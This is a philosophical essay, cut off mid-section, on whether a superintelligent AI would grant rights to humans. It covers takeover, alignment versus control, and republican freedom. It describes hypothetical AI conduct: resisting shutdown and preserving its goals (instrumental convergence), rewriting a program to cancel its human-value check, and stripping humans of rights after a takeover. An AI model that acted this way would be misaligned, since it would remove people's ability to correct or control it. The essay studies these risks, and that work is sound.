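# Would advanced AI systems grant rights to humans, and is the question worth asking if humans cannot control them?

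## The question and where it comes from

Some researchers expect AI systems to become better than people at nearly everything. A few writers, mostly philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists, have asked what would then happen to humans, and in particular whether they would keep any rights. Today humans decide who has rights. They have given some to companies, and campaigners have sought them for animals, trees and rivers. If machines came to hold most of the power, they would make that decision instead, and nobody knows what they would decide.

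A second question is whether the first is worth asking. Many people who take the prospect of advanced AI systems seriously also think that humans could not control them. If they are right, humans could not enforce a right against these systems or overrule a refusal to grant one, so knowing whether the systems would grant rights may be of no use.

### Superintelligence, alignment and takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Sparrow 2023, *Friendly AI will still be our master*). Here the term covers both single AI systems and groups of them. The idea is older than the word. In 1965 the mathematician I.J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good thought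 that a sufficiently capable machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, until the machines left their human designers behind. Muehlhauser (2016), a review of old AI forecasts for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, found that Good first predicted such a machine for 1978 and by 1970 had moved the date to about 1994, give or take ten years. Both dates passed without one. Sparrow wrote in 2023 that many computer scientists still seemed to find the whole discussion silly. The arguments about rights therefore concern what would follow if somebody built a superintelligence.

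Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers, or people in general, want. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a study of legal personality, distinguishes alignment from control, with which it is easily confused. The control problem is whether humans could contain or deactivate a system more capable than they are, and the alignment problem is whether the system's goals would stay consistent with human values. Either can fail alone. A badly aligned system is a nuisance, perhaps an expensive one, if people can still switch it off, and a well aligned system might do no harm even if nobody can. The question about rights becomes pressing when humans have lost control, and the answer then depends a great deal on how well the system is aligned.

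A takeover is an event or process after which AI systems, not humans, decide what happens and humans cannot reverse the change. It does not require a coup. Governments and firms could hand over one decision after another because the machines decide faster and better, until taking the decisions back is no longer practical. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a school of thought in which switching on a superintelligence before solving alignment is an irreversible mistake, because humans could never regain control of it or alter its goals.

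### Minsky's pets

The best-known early statement of the worry appeared in *Life* magazine. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, Darrach (1970) reported on a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute and asked computer scientists about machines much cleverer than people. According to the article, Marvin Minsky of MIT, a founder of AI research, warned that once computers had control, humans might never get it back and would "survive at their sufferance", and that with luck the machines "might decide to keep us as pets".

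In the less famous but more useful passage around that line, Darrach asks what guarantee people have that machines will consider human interests. Minsky answers that there is none unless people provide it, which will be hard. Engineers could program a computer to test its important decisions for their value to human beings, but a computer that writes its own programs could presumably write one that cancels the test, without any malice. Nor could people simply pull the plug. Minsky says that if a country's defence or economy ran on the machine, this would be like cutting off the food supply, and he adds that the Russians were only about three years behind. The same few pages therefore already raise both questions, how the machines would treat people and whether people could do anything about it.

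The remark about pets may be genuine, but it is safest to say only that *Life* attributed it to Minsky, because Muehlhauser gathers evidence that Darrach's reporting was poor. Darrach's article calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Bert Raphael, one of the robot's builders, said that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or out of context, and Minsky wrote a long rebuttal denying quotations that the article attributed to him. The denial that Muehlhauser documents most closely is of a different quotation, a forecast of human-level machines within three to eight years, which Minsky later called "made up". Sparrow's article, published 53 years later, opens with the remark about pets.

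### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Whoever said it, the remark gives no reason to think AI systems would keep humans as pets rather than treat them as partners or kill them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes two general claims that might be a starting point for an answer.

The first is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to ends, and a final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. In one of Bostrom's deliberately silly examples, a system that is superb at prediction and planning devotes itself entirely to counting the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. If the thesis is right, nobody can count on a superintelligence to care about people merely because it is intelligent. But the thesis concerns what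 is possible and doesn't establish much about which goals real systems will have. Bostrom only guesses that a machine that values nothing but the digits of pi is probably easier to build than one that values human welfare.

The second claim, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The machine that computes pi could produce more digits if it had more computers, and would produce no more if somebody switched it off. It therefore has a reason to acquire hardware and to prevent people from switching it off, although its designers put neither into its goal. Bostrom's list also includes keeping one's final goals unchanged (a machine whose goal changed would stop producing digits), improving one's own reasoning, and developing better technology.

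A modest goal does not obviously help. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check that there really are 32, then to check the check. Each round is worth less than the last, but if the system loses nothing by using resources and has no better use for them, it has no reason to stop.

Humans are potential threats because they might interfere, and they consist of matter and live on land that a machine could put to other uses. Bostrom grants that in some situations the best way for the machine to get more digits of pi would be to cooperate with people and promote their welfare. But it would cooperate only as long as that remained the best way.

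Recent papers question how strong the thesis is and how much it predicts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) reviews the leading defences of the thesis, including several mathematical theorems about power-seeking, and concludes that none establishes a version strong enough to support the usual argument that AI systems will disempower humanity. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to formalise the claim and finds at least some truth in it. But he also finds that it may predict little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options gives it more power without knowing its goals. Money, for example, gives more power to someone who wants to buy land than to someone who wants to be left alone. Tarsney finds that the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. A system able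 to grant or refuse rights to humanity would be roughly that kind of agent, so this exception makes the worry about rights harder to dismiss. Bostrom's own qualification gives some reason for doubt even here, because he says the reasoning becomes complicated, in ways that are not well understood, when a superintelligence has to deal with others as powerful as itself.

### From survival to rights

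Minsky's line and Bostrom's theses are mostly about whether humans would survive. Yampolskiy (2018) asks about rights directly in *Human Indignity*, starting from a legal loophole. The law professor Shawn Bayern worked out a scheme in which a person sets up a limited liability company, signs an agreement that software will determine the company's actions, and then withdraws. This leaves a company with no members, run by an algorithm and able to own property and make contracts. Yampolskiy suggests that this precedent might lead legislatures to grant AI systems equal rights openly. Resources would then shift from people to machines, and machines might serve as judges and presidents.

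The last step in the sequence is Yampolskiy's prediction that AI systems, as they grow dominant, "would likely self-grant special (super) rights" to emphasise their superiority, and would remove or reduce the rights of humans, including free speech and the right to have children. He expects them to justify this by citing the relative feeblemindedness of people. He remarks that the reasons scholars now compile for giving rights to AI might be useful one day, "while we are begging to keep some of ours".

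Yampolskiy offers no model or data for any of this, and the motive looks borrowed from human history. Wanting to emphasise one's superiority is a concern with status, and Bostrom had warned in 2012 against assuming that an artificial mind would share the concerns of a social species, such as reputation. A machine indifferent to rank would have no reason to humiliate anyone. It might still take away rights that got in its way, such as the right to own land it could use, so the prediction could come true for a different reason.

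Livingston and Risse (2019), in *The Future Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Humans and Human Rights*, concede that the feasibility of superintelligence is contested, and ask what machines would owe humans and what humans would owe superintelligent machines. These moral questions differ from Yampolskiy's, because a machine might owe people something and not deliver it. Hume and Kant, both of whom they cite, disagree about whether reason would push it to deliver. Risse said in the Carnegie Council interview *AI & Human Rights* (2019) that nobody knows how far off general AI is, so people should think about these matters "now when they are still within the domain of possibilities".

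Most recently, Salib and Goldstein (2026) reversed the question, arguing in the *Virginia Law Review* that humans should consider granting rights to AI systems to make humans safer. In their view, current law leaves the two sides in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever one side does, the other does best by permanently disempowering or destroying it, although both would do better under peace. They contend that certain rights for AI systems could make such attacks less likely.

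### Four outcomes that the question merges

"Would AI systems grant rights to humans?" can mean at least four things: whether humans would survive, whether they would be well off, whether they would hold rights, and whether they would keep political power. People confuse these questions, but the answers could differ.

Humans might survive but not be treated well. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises twelve futures from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*. In one, "Zookeeper", an all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate.

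They might enjoy good treatment without rights. Sparrow's example is the pet of a kind owner, which may have the run of the house but has it only while the owner pleases. A right is something more than a kindness. Risse describes the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 as saying that every single human being has an entitlement to certain protections and provisions, and a favour that the giver can withdraw at will is no entitlement. (Real pets do have some protection from cruelty laws. But people other than the owner make and enforce those, and a superintelligence might have nobody above it.)

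Humans might also hold rights without political power. Yampolskiy's example is voting. Suppose a legislature gives AI systems civil rights and counts each copy of a program as a citizen. If one copy doubles 26 times, there will be about 67 million copies, more than the electorate of most countries. Humans could still vote, and courts might still uphold all their other rights, but human votes would no longer decide anything. Tegmark's "Libertarian Utopia" is partly similar. Humans and superintelligences live in peace there because of property rights, which protect what a person owns but give that person no say over anything else.

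The four do not form a strict order in which each includes the ones before it. In the scenario Tegmark calls "Descendants", AI systems replace humanity but give it a graceful exit, so that people are content and regard the machines as worthy heirs. People are treated well, but the species does not survive. A person can also hold every right on paper and still be destitute. Even a very good argument that AI systems would let humans live does not show that they would owe humans anything, let alone that humans would go on governing themselves, though it is often treated as if it did.

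### The moot-question objection

Many people who write about superintelligence doubt that humans could control it. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects many such statements, including one that superintelligences "could control us, if they chose to, because they are smarter than us". In a footnote on a different subject, Bostrom mentions the standard decision-theory result that information has zero value for you if it will never affect any of your decisions, unless you value knowledge for its own sake. The moot-question objection combines these two ideas. If humans cannot control a superintelligence, they can neither enforce nor change its decision about their rights. Knowing the decision in advance would therefore not change anything humans do, so there is no point in asking what it would be.

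## What it would mean for humans to hold rights under a more powerful AI

Lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. A superintelligence could give humans some of them much more easily than others, and it may be unable to give one of them at all, however well disposed it is. The moot-question objection misses these differences because it treats granting rights as a single yes-or-no decision.

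### Hohfeld's four relations

The American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) broke rights down into four basic relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* (2005) illustrates them with everyday cases:

- A liberty, which the encyclopedia calls a privilege, is the absence of a duty. You may pick up a shell on the beach because you have no duty to leave it there.
- A claim is a duty that somebody else owes you. An employee has a claim to her wages because her employer owes them to her.
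- A power is the ability to change what people may or must do. A ship's captain who orders a midshipman to scrub the deck gives him a duty that he did not have a minute earlier.
- An immunity is the absence of such a power in somebody else. The US Congress has no authority under the Constitution to make citizens kneel before a cross every day, so citizens have an immunity against it.

Most familiar rights combine all four. If you own a computer, you have the liberty to use it, a claim that others leave it alone, the power to lend or sell it, and an immunity, because nobody else can sell it or waive your claim for you. The immunity has limits, since the state may take the computer as evidence in a criminal case.

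If a single superintelligence made and enforced the law and wanted to be generous, it could grant humans liberties while giving up little, because a liberty is only a lack of prohibition. A person can have a liberty without being able to use it. The encyclopedia gives the example of a spy who still has permission to enter a secret facility while sitting in a foreign prison. Humans might likewise be permitted to settle on Mars but have no rocket to get there. The AI could also create claims by accepting duties, such as a duty not to build data centres on inhabited land, and by imposing the same duties on lesser machines. It could also give people powers, such as a veto over construction near their towns.

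The AI could take back all of these rights by changing the law that created them. If it builds on the land while the residents' claim stands, it wrongs them, but if it repeals the claim first, it legally wrongs nobody. To rule out repeal, humans would need an immunity, which exists only where the other party is unable to make the change. The AI could give humans immunities against everyone below it, but it could only write a rule against repealing their rights itself. Judges and officials can treat an act of Congress as void when it oversteps the Constitution, but there might be nobody who could do the same if a superintelligence overstepped its own constitution.

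### Kindness, policy and permission

Suppose the AI delivers food to a town every week. The residents may be unable to tell whether they have a right to the food. The AI might be delivering it out of kindness, or because it is studying the town and will stop when the study ends. Or it might merely permit people to take food from its stores, which gives them a liberty to take it but no claim that the stores be kept full, or even unlocked. People eat in all three cases, but the AI could stop providing food without wronging anyone.

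If the townspeople have a right to the food, the AI owes it to them. Philosophers call this a directed duty. The encyclopedia contrasts it with rich people's duty to give to charity, which they do not owe to any particular person. A rich person who gives nothing may act wrongly without wronging anyone in particular. Someone who breaks a directed duty wrongs the person they owed it to, and will normally owe that person an apology and compensation too.

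A right also excludes some considerations from a decision. If you have promised to check on a friend's houseplants, not feeling like it is no longer a reason to stay at home, although an emergency still might be. The philosopher Joseph Raz calls a reason that rules out other reasons in this way an exclusionary reason. We would therefore learn much more about the town's rights from a week when the deliveries have become a nuisance to the AI than from the weeks when they suit it.

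### Two senses of "grant"

Legal rights come from a society's laws, while moral rights rest on moral reasons. If humans have moral rights, they have them regardless of what laws anyone passes. For example, a child's right not to be abused does not depend on a contract or statute, and everyone else has a duty not to abuse the child.

The word "grant" therefore has two senses. An AI that controlled the law could grant a legal right by creating it. It could not create a moral right that humans already hold. It could only recognise that right, and then respect it or violate it. A machine that killed everyone would violate their right to life without abolishing it. (This assumes that the machine is the kind of thing that can have duties. A landslide violates nobody's rights.)

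Moral rights may also cover less than people would like. Onora O'Neill has argued that without institutions it is unclear who has a duty to provide health care, whereas everyone can refrain from assault. So a moral claim that an AI should not kill people is easier to defend than a claim that it should keep them in comfort. If one AI held nearly all the world's resources, though, any duty to provide for people would clearly fall on it.

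Legal rights depend on whoever runs the legal system. According to *From Slaves to Synths?*, the state in practice decides who is recognized as a person before the law, and the question may one day become whether AI systems "will recognize us". Human courts have not set an encouraging precedent. When campaigners sought the release of two chimpanzees, Tommy and Kiko, the courts acknowledged the animals' intelligence but refused to treat them as persons, on the grounds that rights require duties in return. Critics pointed out that infants and people in comas have no such duties either. An AI legislature might find that humans cannot perform the duties of a citizen in its society, and refuse to treat them as persons for the same reason.

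A superintelligence might enforce the rights humans hold against one another, or against less capable machines, better than any police force. But it would also be the only available enforcer of human rights against itself, so upholding them would require it to restrain itself.

### Sparrow's argument

In Sparrow's view, this missing protection would make humans unfree even if the AI always treated them well. He takes his idea of freedom from Philip Pettit, the leading theorist of republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy that goes back to Rome and is unrelated to the American party. For republicans, a person is free only if nobody dominates her. In the 1997 definition that Sparrow quotes, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary when the stronger party can interfere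 at will and nothing forces it to follow the interests of the person affected, as she herself judges them. Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled" to "arbitrary", but the idea is the same. Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, identifies freedom with not being subject to the will of another, "even a benevolent other".

Sparrow's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To be free, it is not enough that nobody interferes with you. Nobody may have the power to interfere with you arbitrarily.
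2. Power over people is compatible with their freedom only if they can contest its use and, when its holder fails to convince them, check it. The ultimate check on a government is that its citizens can overthrow it.
3. A superintelligence could defeat human attempts to limit its power.
4. So even a friendly superintelligence could interfere with humans arbitrarily, and the only thing preventing it would be that it did not want to.
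5. So it would dominate humans, and they would be unfree.

He concludes that a concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to halt research that might produce a superintelligence.

Steps 1 and 2 come from Pettit. Sparrow takes step 3 from writers on superintelligence, for whom he says it is "an article of faith", and does not defend it himself. Someone who expects humans to stay in control can therefore accept the rest of the argument without worrying.

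Step 2 answers the objection that a friendly AI might ask people what they want and then carry it out, as a civil service does for a parliament. Sparrow sees some merit in this objection, but he argues that power must be "hostage to reason". An AI that listens to human reasons does not meet that condition if humans cannot stop it when it rejects those reasons.

Sparrow also applies Pettit's "eyeball test" of whether people can look each other in the eye without fear or deference. Humans would fail it because they would have a strong incentive to pander to the AI, much as dogs and cats work to please the people who feed them. Sparrow does not use Hohfeld's vocabulary, but in those terms a person needs an immunity to be free, and a friendly AI's good behaviour does not provide one.

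### Replies to Sparrow

Sparrow considers whether an AI could make itself unable to act against humans. He argues that a machine that merely never wants to harm people still dominates them, because it could harm them if it wanted to. People would be free only if the machine's design made it impossible for it ever to want to harm them. Sparrow doubts that such a machine would count as a genuine agent, and that people could impose this limit on a superintelligence. He also warns that the machine's fixed idea of human interests might come to differ from what humans themselves think.

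Pettit's theory leaves a little more room. *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (Simpson 2017) reports that Pettit accepts restraints that put interference "cognitively off the menu", and that he allows a restraint inside the stronger party's own mind to count if it disables that party, as a phobia does. Something like a phobia of harming people would therefore qualify in an AI, but a firm resolution not to harm them would not. Bostrom's point that agents tend to preserve their final goals is some reason to expect a friendly AI to stay friendly, but its friendliness would still be only a resolution.

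Some philosophers think this difference is imaginary. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism*, an objection dating to William Paley in 1785 is that "non-domination" is just an obscure name for being secure from interference. If so, people are fully free under a machine that is certain to leave them alone. Republicans answer that a kinder master is still a master. This is persuasive for human masters, whose moods change, but it seems less so as the chance that the master will change approaches zero. Sparrow himself admits that such a machine pushes republican intuitions to their limits.

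Several AIs of similar strength might protect humans by checking one another. Republican theorists disagree about whether such protection counts as freedom. Lovett and Pettit (2019) explain in *Preserving Republican Freedom* that some think the weaker party must control the stronger one, at least indirectly, while others are satisfied if allies or a constitution control it.

Simpson's example of three masters who share a slave fits this case well. No master is strong enough to interfere with the slave alone, but any two are. If one master is eager to interfere, the slave depends on the goodwill of both the others, since either could join him. Simpson argues that the slave is unfree even if all three are kind, because they might change their minds and combine. A possible defence of Pettit uses a test proposed by the philosopher Niko Kolodny, which is whether one party would succeed if it tried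 to interfere while everyone else's will stayed fixed. By that test, no AI dominates humans as long as none would help another. This protection is worth having, but it lasts only until one of the AIs turns hostile, because humans would then depend on the goodwill of each of the others.

A more awkward reply is that humans already live under states that no individual could resist. Pettit answers that citizens control the state together, through voting, protest, civil disobedience and, at the limit, revolution. Simpson thinks this answer ruins the theory, because a people strong enough to check the state is also strong enough to crush any one of its members. He imagines a Dalit, a member of the group once called untouchable, drawing water from a village well where earlier generations might have lynched him for it. Everyone in the village now rejects caste, but only their convictions protect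 him. Pettit does not count convictions as a check, so under his theory the man is still unfree. The same reasoning applies to everyone who lives among other people, so if Simpson is right, humans have no republican freedom that an AI could take away.

Lovett and Pettit reject Simpson's argument, but they grant that total protection is impossible and ask for enough that people can pass the eyeball test. On this reading freedom comes in degrees, which helps Sparrow, because a superintelligence could dominate people far more than a state can. A government needs soldiers, clerks and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. Simpson quotes Hobbes's remark that the weakest person has strength enough to kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Kings and presidents are vulnerable in this way, but Sparrow claims in step 3 of his argument that a superintelligence would not be.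 People who accept some domination by the state need not accept unlimited domination.

Even if Sparrow is right about freedom, people may care more about other things. If a community regulated every detail of life by known, non-arbitrary rules, nobody there would have arbitrary power over anybody, but hardly anyone would want to live there. Children live under considerable arbitrary power, yet most gain greatly from having parents. (The encyclopedia's reply is that the law did well to reduce that power by giving children rights, even though it could not remove it without destroying family life.) Non-domination therefore looks like one good among several, and someone who expects a friendly AI to cure most diseases might give some of it up.

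Sparrow accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he thinks the benefits would have to be spectacular. But his argument doesn't support his claim that work on friendly AI is a distraction. If somebody is going to build a superintelligence regardless, it matters a great deal whether it is a kind master or a murderous one. People can work on making it kind while still opposing the building of any superintelligence.

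### Peaceful disempowerment

Matthew Barnett, who has argued for giving AI systems legal freedoms, describes a future he calls peaceful disempowerment, in which the human share of wealth, prestige and decision-making eventually shrinks to a very low level without war or catastrophe. Humans keep their legal rights, and nobody steals their wealth. He compares them to the landowning aristocrats of the Industrial Revolution, who lost their dominance within a century or two, though many stayed rich, often by investing in industry.

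Barnett also doubts that humans are entitled to remain dominant. People let children grow up, gain legal freedoms and become powerful, and he sees no good reason to deny the same to a machine with a sufficiently sophisticated mind just because it is not biological.

His definition of a peaceful transition includes the survival of human rights, so a transition in which AI systems abolished those rights would not count as peaceful. The definition therefore describes a possible future but gives no evidence that it would last.

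On Sparrow's view, AI systems would come to dominate humans gradually. At the start, humans own most of the wealth, run the courts and could reverse the whole development, so the AI systems do not dominate them. By the end, the AI systems could repeal every human right if they chose. They may not have repealed any, and there may be no particular day on which anything changed, but humans now hold their rights only because the AI systems allow it. Sparrow's view does not imply that the systems would take those rights away, but peaceful disempowerment would fail Sparrow's standard even if they never did.

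Barnett's comparisons with aristocrats and ageing parents support his argument less than they seem to. Aristocrats who lost their dominance still had a share in the courts and parliaments they lived under, and ageing parents and their grown children are subject to a law that neither can rewrite. If AI systems lived under a law that none of them could change alone, humans would have something close to an immunity, at least until the AI systems agreed to change the law. Barnett thinks that AI systems with legal freedoms would have good reason to keep the peace, but they could have that incentive whether or not humans counted as free.

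### A slave-owner, a wildlife reserve and a small state

Republican philosophers use the example of a kind slave-owner, who could whip his slaves whenever he liked, with the law's protection, but mostly leaves them alone. The slaves have permissions from him but no legal claims against him, let alone immunities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the example of a slave who learns to read his master's moods and so suffers less and less interference. His life improves, but few people would say that he is becoming free. Frederick Douglass, a former slave, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated". If people have moral rights at all, slaves had them while they were enslaved, and their owners violated them.

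The comparison with slavery may even be too favourable to the AI. Slavery depended on the help of other people, such as the northerners who, as Lovett and Pettit mention, enforced the Fugitive Slave Act, and a state could abolish it over the owners' objections. A superintelligence might need nobody's help, and no state would have power over it.

Animals in a wildlife reserve may be safer than slaves, but it is less clear that they can hold rights. The wardens have a duty to keep poachers out, but they may owe it to their employer or the public rather than to the elephants, and the people who run the reserve can move its boundary or cull a herd. Whether an elephant can hold a right depends on what rights are for. On the interest theory, a right serves its holder's interests, so an elephant could have one. On the will theory, a right gives its holder control over somebody else's duty, so only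 a being able to insist on the duty or waive it can have one. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person with human guardians, and *From Slaves to Synths?* describes the purpose as "to safeguard rather than empower". A superintelligence could keep humans on similar terms, with a machine as the guardian that speaks for them. Unlike a river, humans would have opinions about their guardian and could hold rights even under the more demanding will theory. If the guardian never consulted them, they would be safe but have no control over the duties that protected them.

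A small state with a treaty comes closer to what most people probably hope for. Its citizens vote, own property and sue one another in their own courts, and the great power next door has promised not to interfere. A colony under benign neglect has no such promise. Joseph Priestley said of the lightly governed American colonists that the power that could make them pay one penny could make them pay their last. The treaty gives the small state a claim against the great power, but there may be no court that can enforce it.

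How much this matters depends on how it affects the people who live there. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, is willing to assume that the domination of a collective matters, if it does, because of its effect on the individuals within it. It is therefore relevant whether the small state's newspapers avoid annoying the neighbour, and whether people plan their lives around what it might do. If they do, the great power is shaping their lives without breaking its promise. If they don't, and the treaty has held for generations, most of them would say that they have rights. They would be correct about their rights against one another and their own government, but all they have against the neighbour is a promise they cannot enforce. Humans with such a treaty from a superintelligence would be in the same position, except that a small state can sometimes turn to another great power,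 and humans could do that only if there were more than one superintelligence.

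## Would moral reasoning lead a superintelligence to respect humans?

If humans cannot enforce a superintelligence's promises, whether it keeps them depends on its own reasons. It might keep them because doing so is right. Some people hope that a machine far better than humans at chess and chemistry would also be far better at seeing what is right, and history gives this hope some support. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, recalls the philosopher Peter Singer's account of an expanding circle, in which people first cared about themselves, their families and their tribes, and later extended that concern to other nations and races. If better reasoning drove the expansion, a machine that reasons better than humans might extend its concern to them.

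The hope depends on four premises:

1. There are moral truths, or requirements of reason, that hold for every rational being.
2. A sufficiently intelligent AI system would find them.
3. Having found them, it would act on them.
4. Acting on them would protect humans.

Hendrycks, who merges the first two premises, thinks any of the premises could be true but that it would be folly to bet the future of humanity on all of them. For example, if each of the four had a 75% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all four being true would be about 32%. The chance that humans would be safe could be higher, because an AI might protect them for other reasons, such as its makers having successfully trained it to.

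### Moral truth and its discovery

People disagree a great deal about morality. Hendrycks notes that many people in the West consider arranged marriages unethical, while many people in India are shocked that Westerners put their parents in retirement homes. He also says that some ideas, such as fairness, appear in every culture. Disagreement alone doesn't refute the first premise, since people have disagreed about many questions that have a correct answer.

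A more worrying possibility is that morality might have correct answers that depend on human attitudes. English grammar has correct answers too, but a Martian could learn all of them and still have no reason to speak English. If morality is like grammar in this respect, a superintelligence could know every moral truth and regard them all as facts about humans that give it no reason to act.

The expanding circle is also weaker evidence than it looks. Many of the people it eventually included had argued, gone on strike or taken up arms to get in, so better reasoning was at most part of the cause. Animals can do none of these things, and humans kill far more of them for food than they did two centuries ago, despite now knowing far more about their minds.

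Bostrom is hopeful about the second premise, with a condition. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), he says that a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking "to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit". Part of ethics clearly is, since a clever reasoner will find contradictions in a moral code faster than a stupid one and will better predict the effects of following it. But experience may never expose a false moral belief in the way that a bridge's collapse can expose false physics. Two people can each remove every contradiction from their views and still disagree because they started from different assumptions.

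Humans would also have trouble recognising a moral discovery made by a superintelligence. Risse (2018), in *Human Rights and Artificial Intelligence*, asks how people could know that a superintelligence's strange values were mistaken if it is by definition much smarter than they are. If it claimed that morality requires flooding an inhabited country, people could not easily tell whether the claim was a discovery, an error or a lie.

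### Hume and Kant on what reason requires

The third premise has the longest history. Risse treats the debate over it as continuing a dispute between David Hume and Immanuel Kant about whether rationality determines a being's values.

Hume thought that reason alone does not determine what we want. It can tell you which road leads to the village, but whether you go there depends on your desires. On this view, a being of any intelligence could have any goal, even one as absurd as maximising the number of paperclips in the universe, and any attitude towards humans.

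Kant derived morality from rationality itself. His Categorical Imperative forbids rational beings to treat themselves or one another purely as instruments, which rules out gratuitous violence and deception. In another version, it requires them to act only in ways that would still work if everyone acted likewise. Stealing fails this test because there would be no property to steal if everybody stole, and lying fails because communication would break down. Kant thought that anyone who violates other rational beings contradicts himself. In Risse's reconstruction, the argument is roughly this:

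1. Things have value only because rational beings choose them.
2. So anyone who values anything is committed to valuing the capacity to value.
3. Other rational beings have relevantly the same capacity.
4. So anyone who tramples on other rational beings in pursuit of his own interests is trampling on something he must value in himself.

Suppose a machine wants to turn an accountant into paperclips. On Kant's view, the paperclips matter only because the machine has chosen them, so it must value its power to choose. The accountant has this power too, so the machine must also value it in her. The machine's far greater intelligence makes no difference, because the argument depends only on whether she has the capacity, and Risse thinks humans are arguably rational enough to qualify. If Kant is right, people have nothing to fear from a superintelligence. It might even be a moral example to them,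 because it would lack the loyalty to small groups that humans inherited from the Stone Age.

A defender of Hume can dispute step 2. The machine may value its power of choosing only because it needs that power to get paperclips. The accountant's power of choosing produces no paperclips, so the machine would have no reason to value it. Or the defender can accept step 2 and dispute step 4. A chess player who wants to win does not contradict herself by wanting her opponent to lose, even though her opponent wants to win just as much.

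Kantians reply that chess players share a game that both have reasons to play, and that "because it is mine" is not a reason to value a capacity. If the capacity itself matters, it must matter wherever it occurs. I think the central disagreement is about what a reason is.

A Kantian holds that a reason must apply to anyone in the same position, while a Humean sees nothing irrational in caring only about one's own case. The philosopher Allan Gibbard illustrates the Humean view with a coherent Caligula, who wants as much suffering in the world as possible and pursues it consistently. If such a person is possible, consistency does not guarantee morality.

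Risse leaves the question open. Many able philosophers have rejected Kant's argument, and nobody knows how a superintelligence would judge it. He adds a more modest possibility from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, that a superintelligence might respond appropriately to whatever is valuable around it. The abilities of the human brain are astounding and arguably deserve respect. But so do the abilities of animals, and humans have mostly used animals as tools. Risse hopes that a superintelligence would treat humans better than humans have treated animals.

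The dispute has practical consequences if each machine could design a better one, as Good argued and Chalmers discusses in *The Singularity* (2010). If Hume is right, greater intelligence would not correct a bad goal in the first generation. If Kant is right, later generations should be morally better than earlier ones, and the most dangerous period might be when machines are powerful but not yet very rational.

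Even an AI that recognises a moral requirement may not follow it. People often know what is right and do something else, and Hendrycks sees no reason why AI systems could not do the same. He also expects competition to favour less scrupulous systems. A company's AI that never breaks the law has fewer options than one that breaks it whenever the likely fine is smaller than the profit, and firms will copy whichever makes more money. If Kant is right about all sufficiently rational beings, this competition could not produce a superintelligence that is both fully rational and immoral. But it could produce one that is dangerous because it is very good at making money and winning wars.

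### Does orthogonality depend on Hume?

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. It would follow easily from Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, since learning a moral truth would then not change the behavior of an AI that didn't already want to be moral. Bostrom himself makes the comparison with Hume, but he argues that the thesis could hold even if some beliefs do motivate on their own. An AI might have a moral belief that motivates it slightly and a much stronger desire for paperclips. It might also become very good at planning without ever forming the moral belief. Or its mind might be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs or desires.

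Bostrom allows a few exceptions to his thesis that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long, and a very simple mind may have no room for complicated motives. Neither exception is a reason to expect a superintelligence to respect humans.

*The Domain of Orthogonality*, a reply to Bostrom, argues that the exceptions are much larger, because if moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, a significant share of the combinations of goals and intelligence becomes impossible. This is plausible if being intelligent includes grasping all the important truths, but Bostrom means only skill at finding means to ends. His definition may be a poor account of wisdom, but it is the right one for this purpose, because that skill would make a hostile machine dangerous even if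 the machine were not intelligent in the fuller sense.

The thesis therefore still holds as a claim about which minds are possible. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* criticizes effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do the most good, for treating it as nearly certain. Some of that confidence is fair, but people often extend it to the claim that real AI systems will have goals unrelated to human morality, and the thesis does not support that claim.

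### Petersen's route from goals to ethics

In *Superintelligence as superethical*, Petersen (2016) argues, mostly from assumptions Bostrom already accepts, that a superintelligence would probably be ethical. He starts with how hard it is to specify a machine's goal. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or whether a clip counts if it is 20 nanometres long or can never hold paper because the machine has turned all the paper into clips. Programmers could not answer every such question in advance, so the machine would have to learn what its goal is.

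This raises a puzzle that Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. Learning means getting closer to some standard, but any standard used to correct a final goal would seem to be the real final goal. Petersen answers that the standard can be coherence, which has too little content to count as a goal itself. People do something like this when they work out what they want from life. They start with a vague aim such as happiness, then adjust their aims, plans and beliefs until these fit together.

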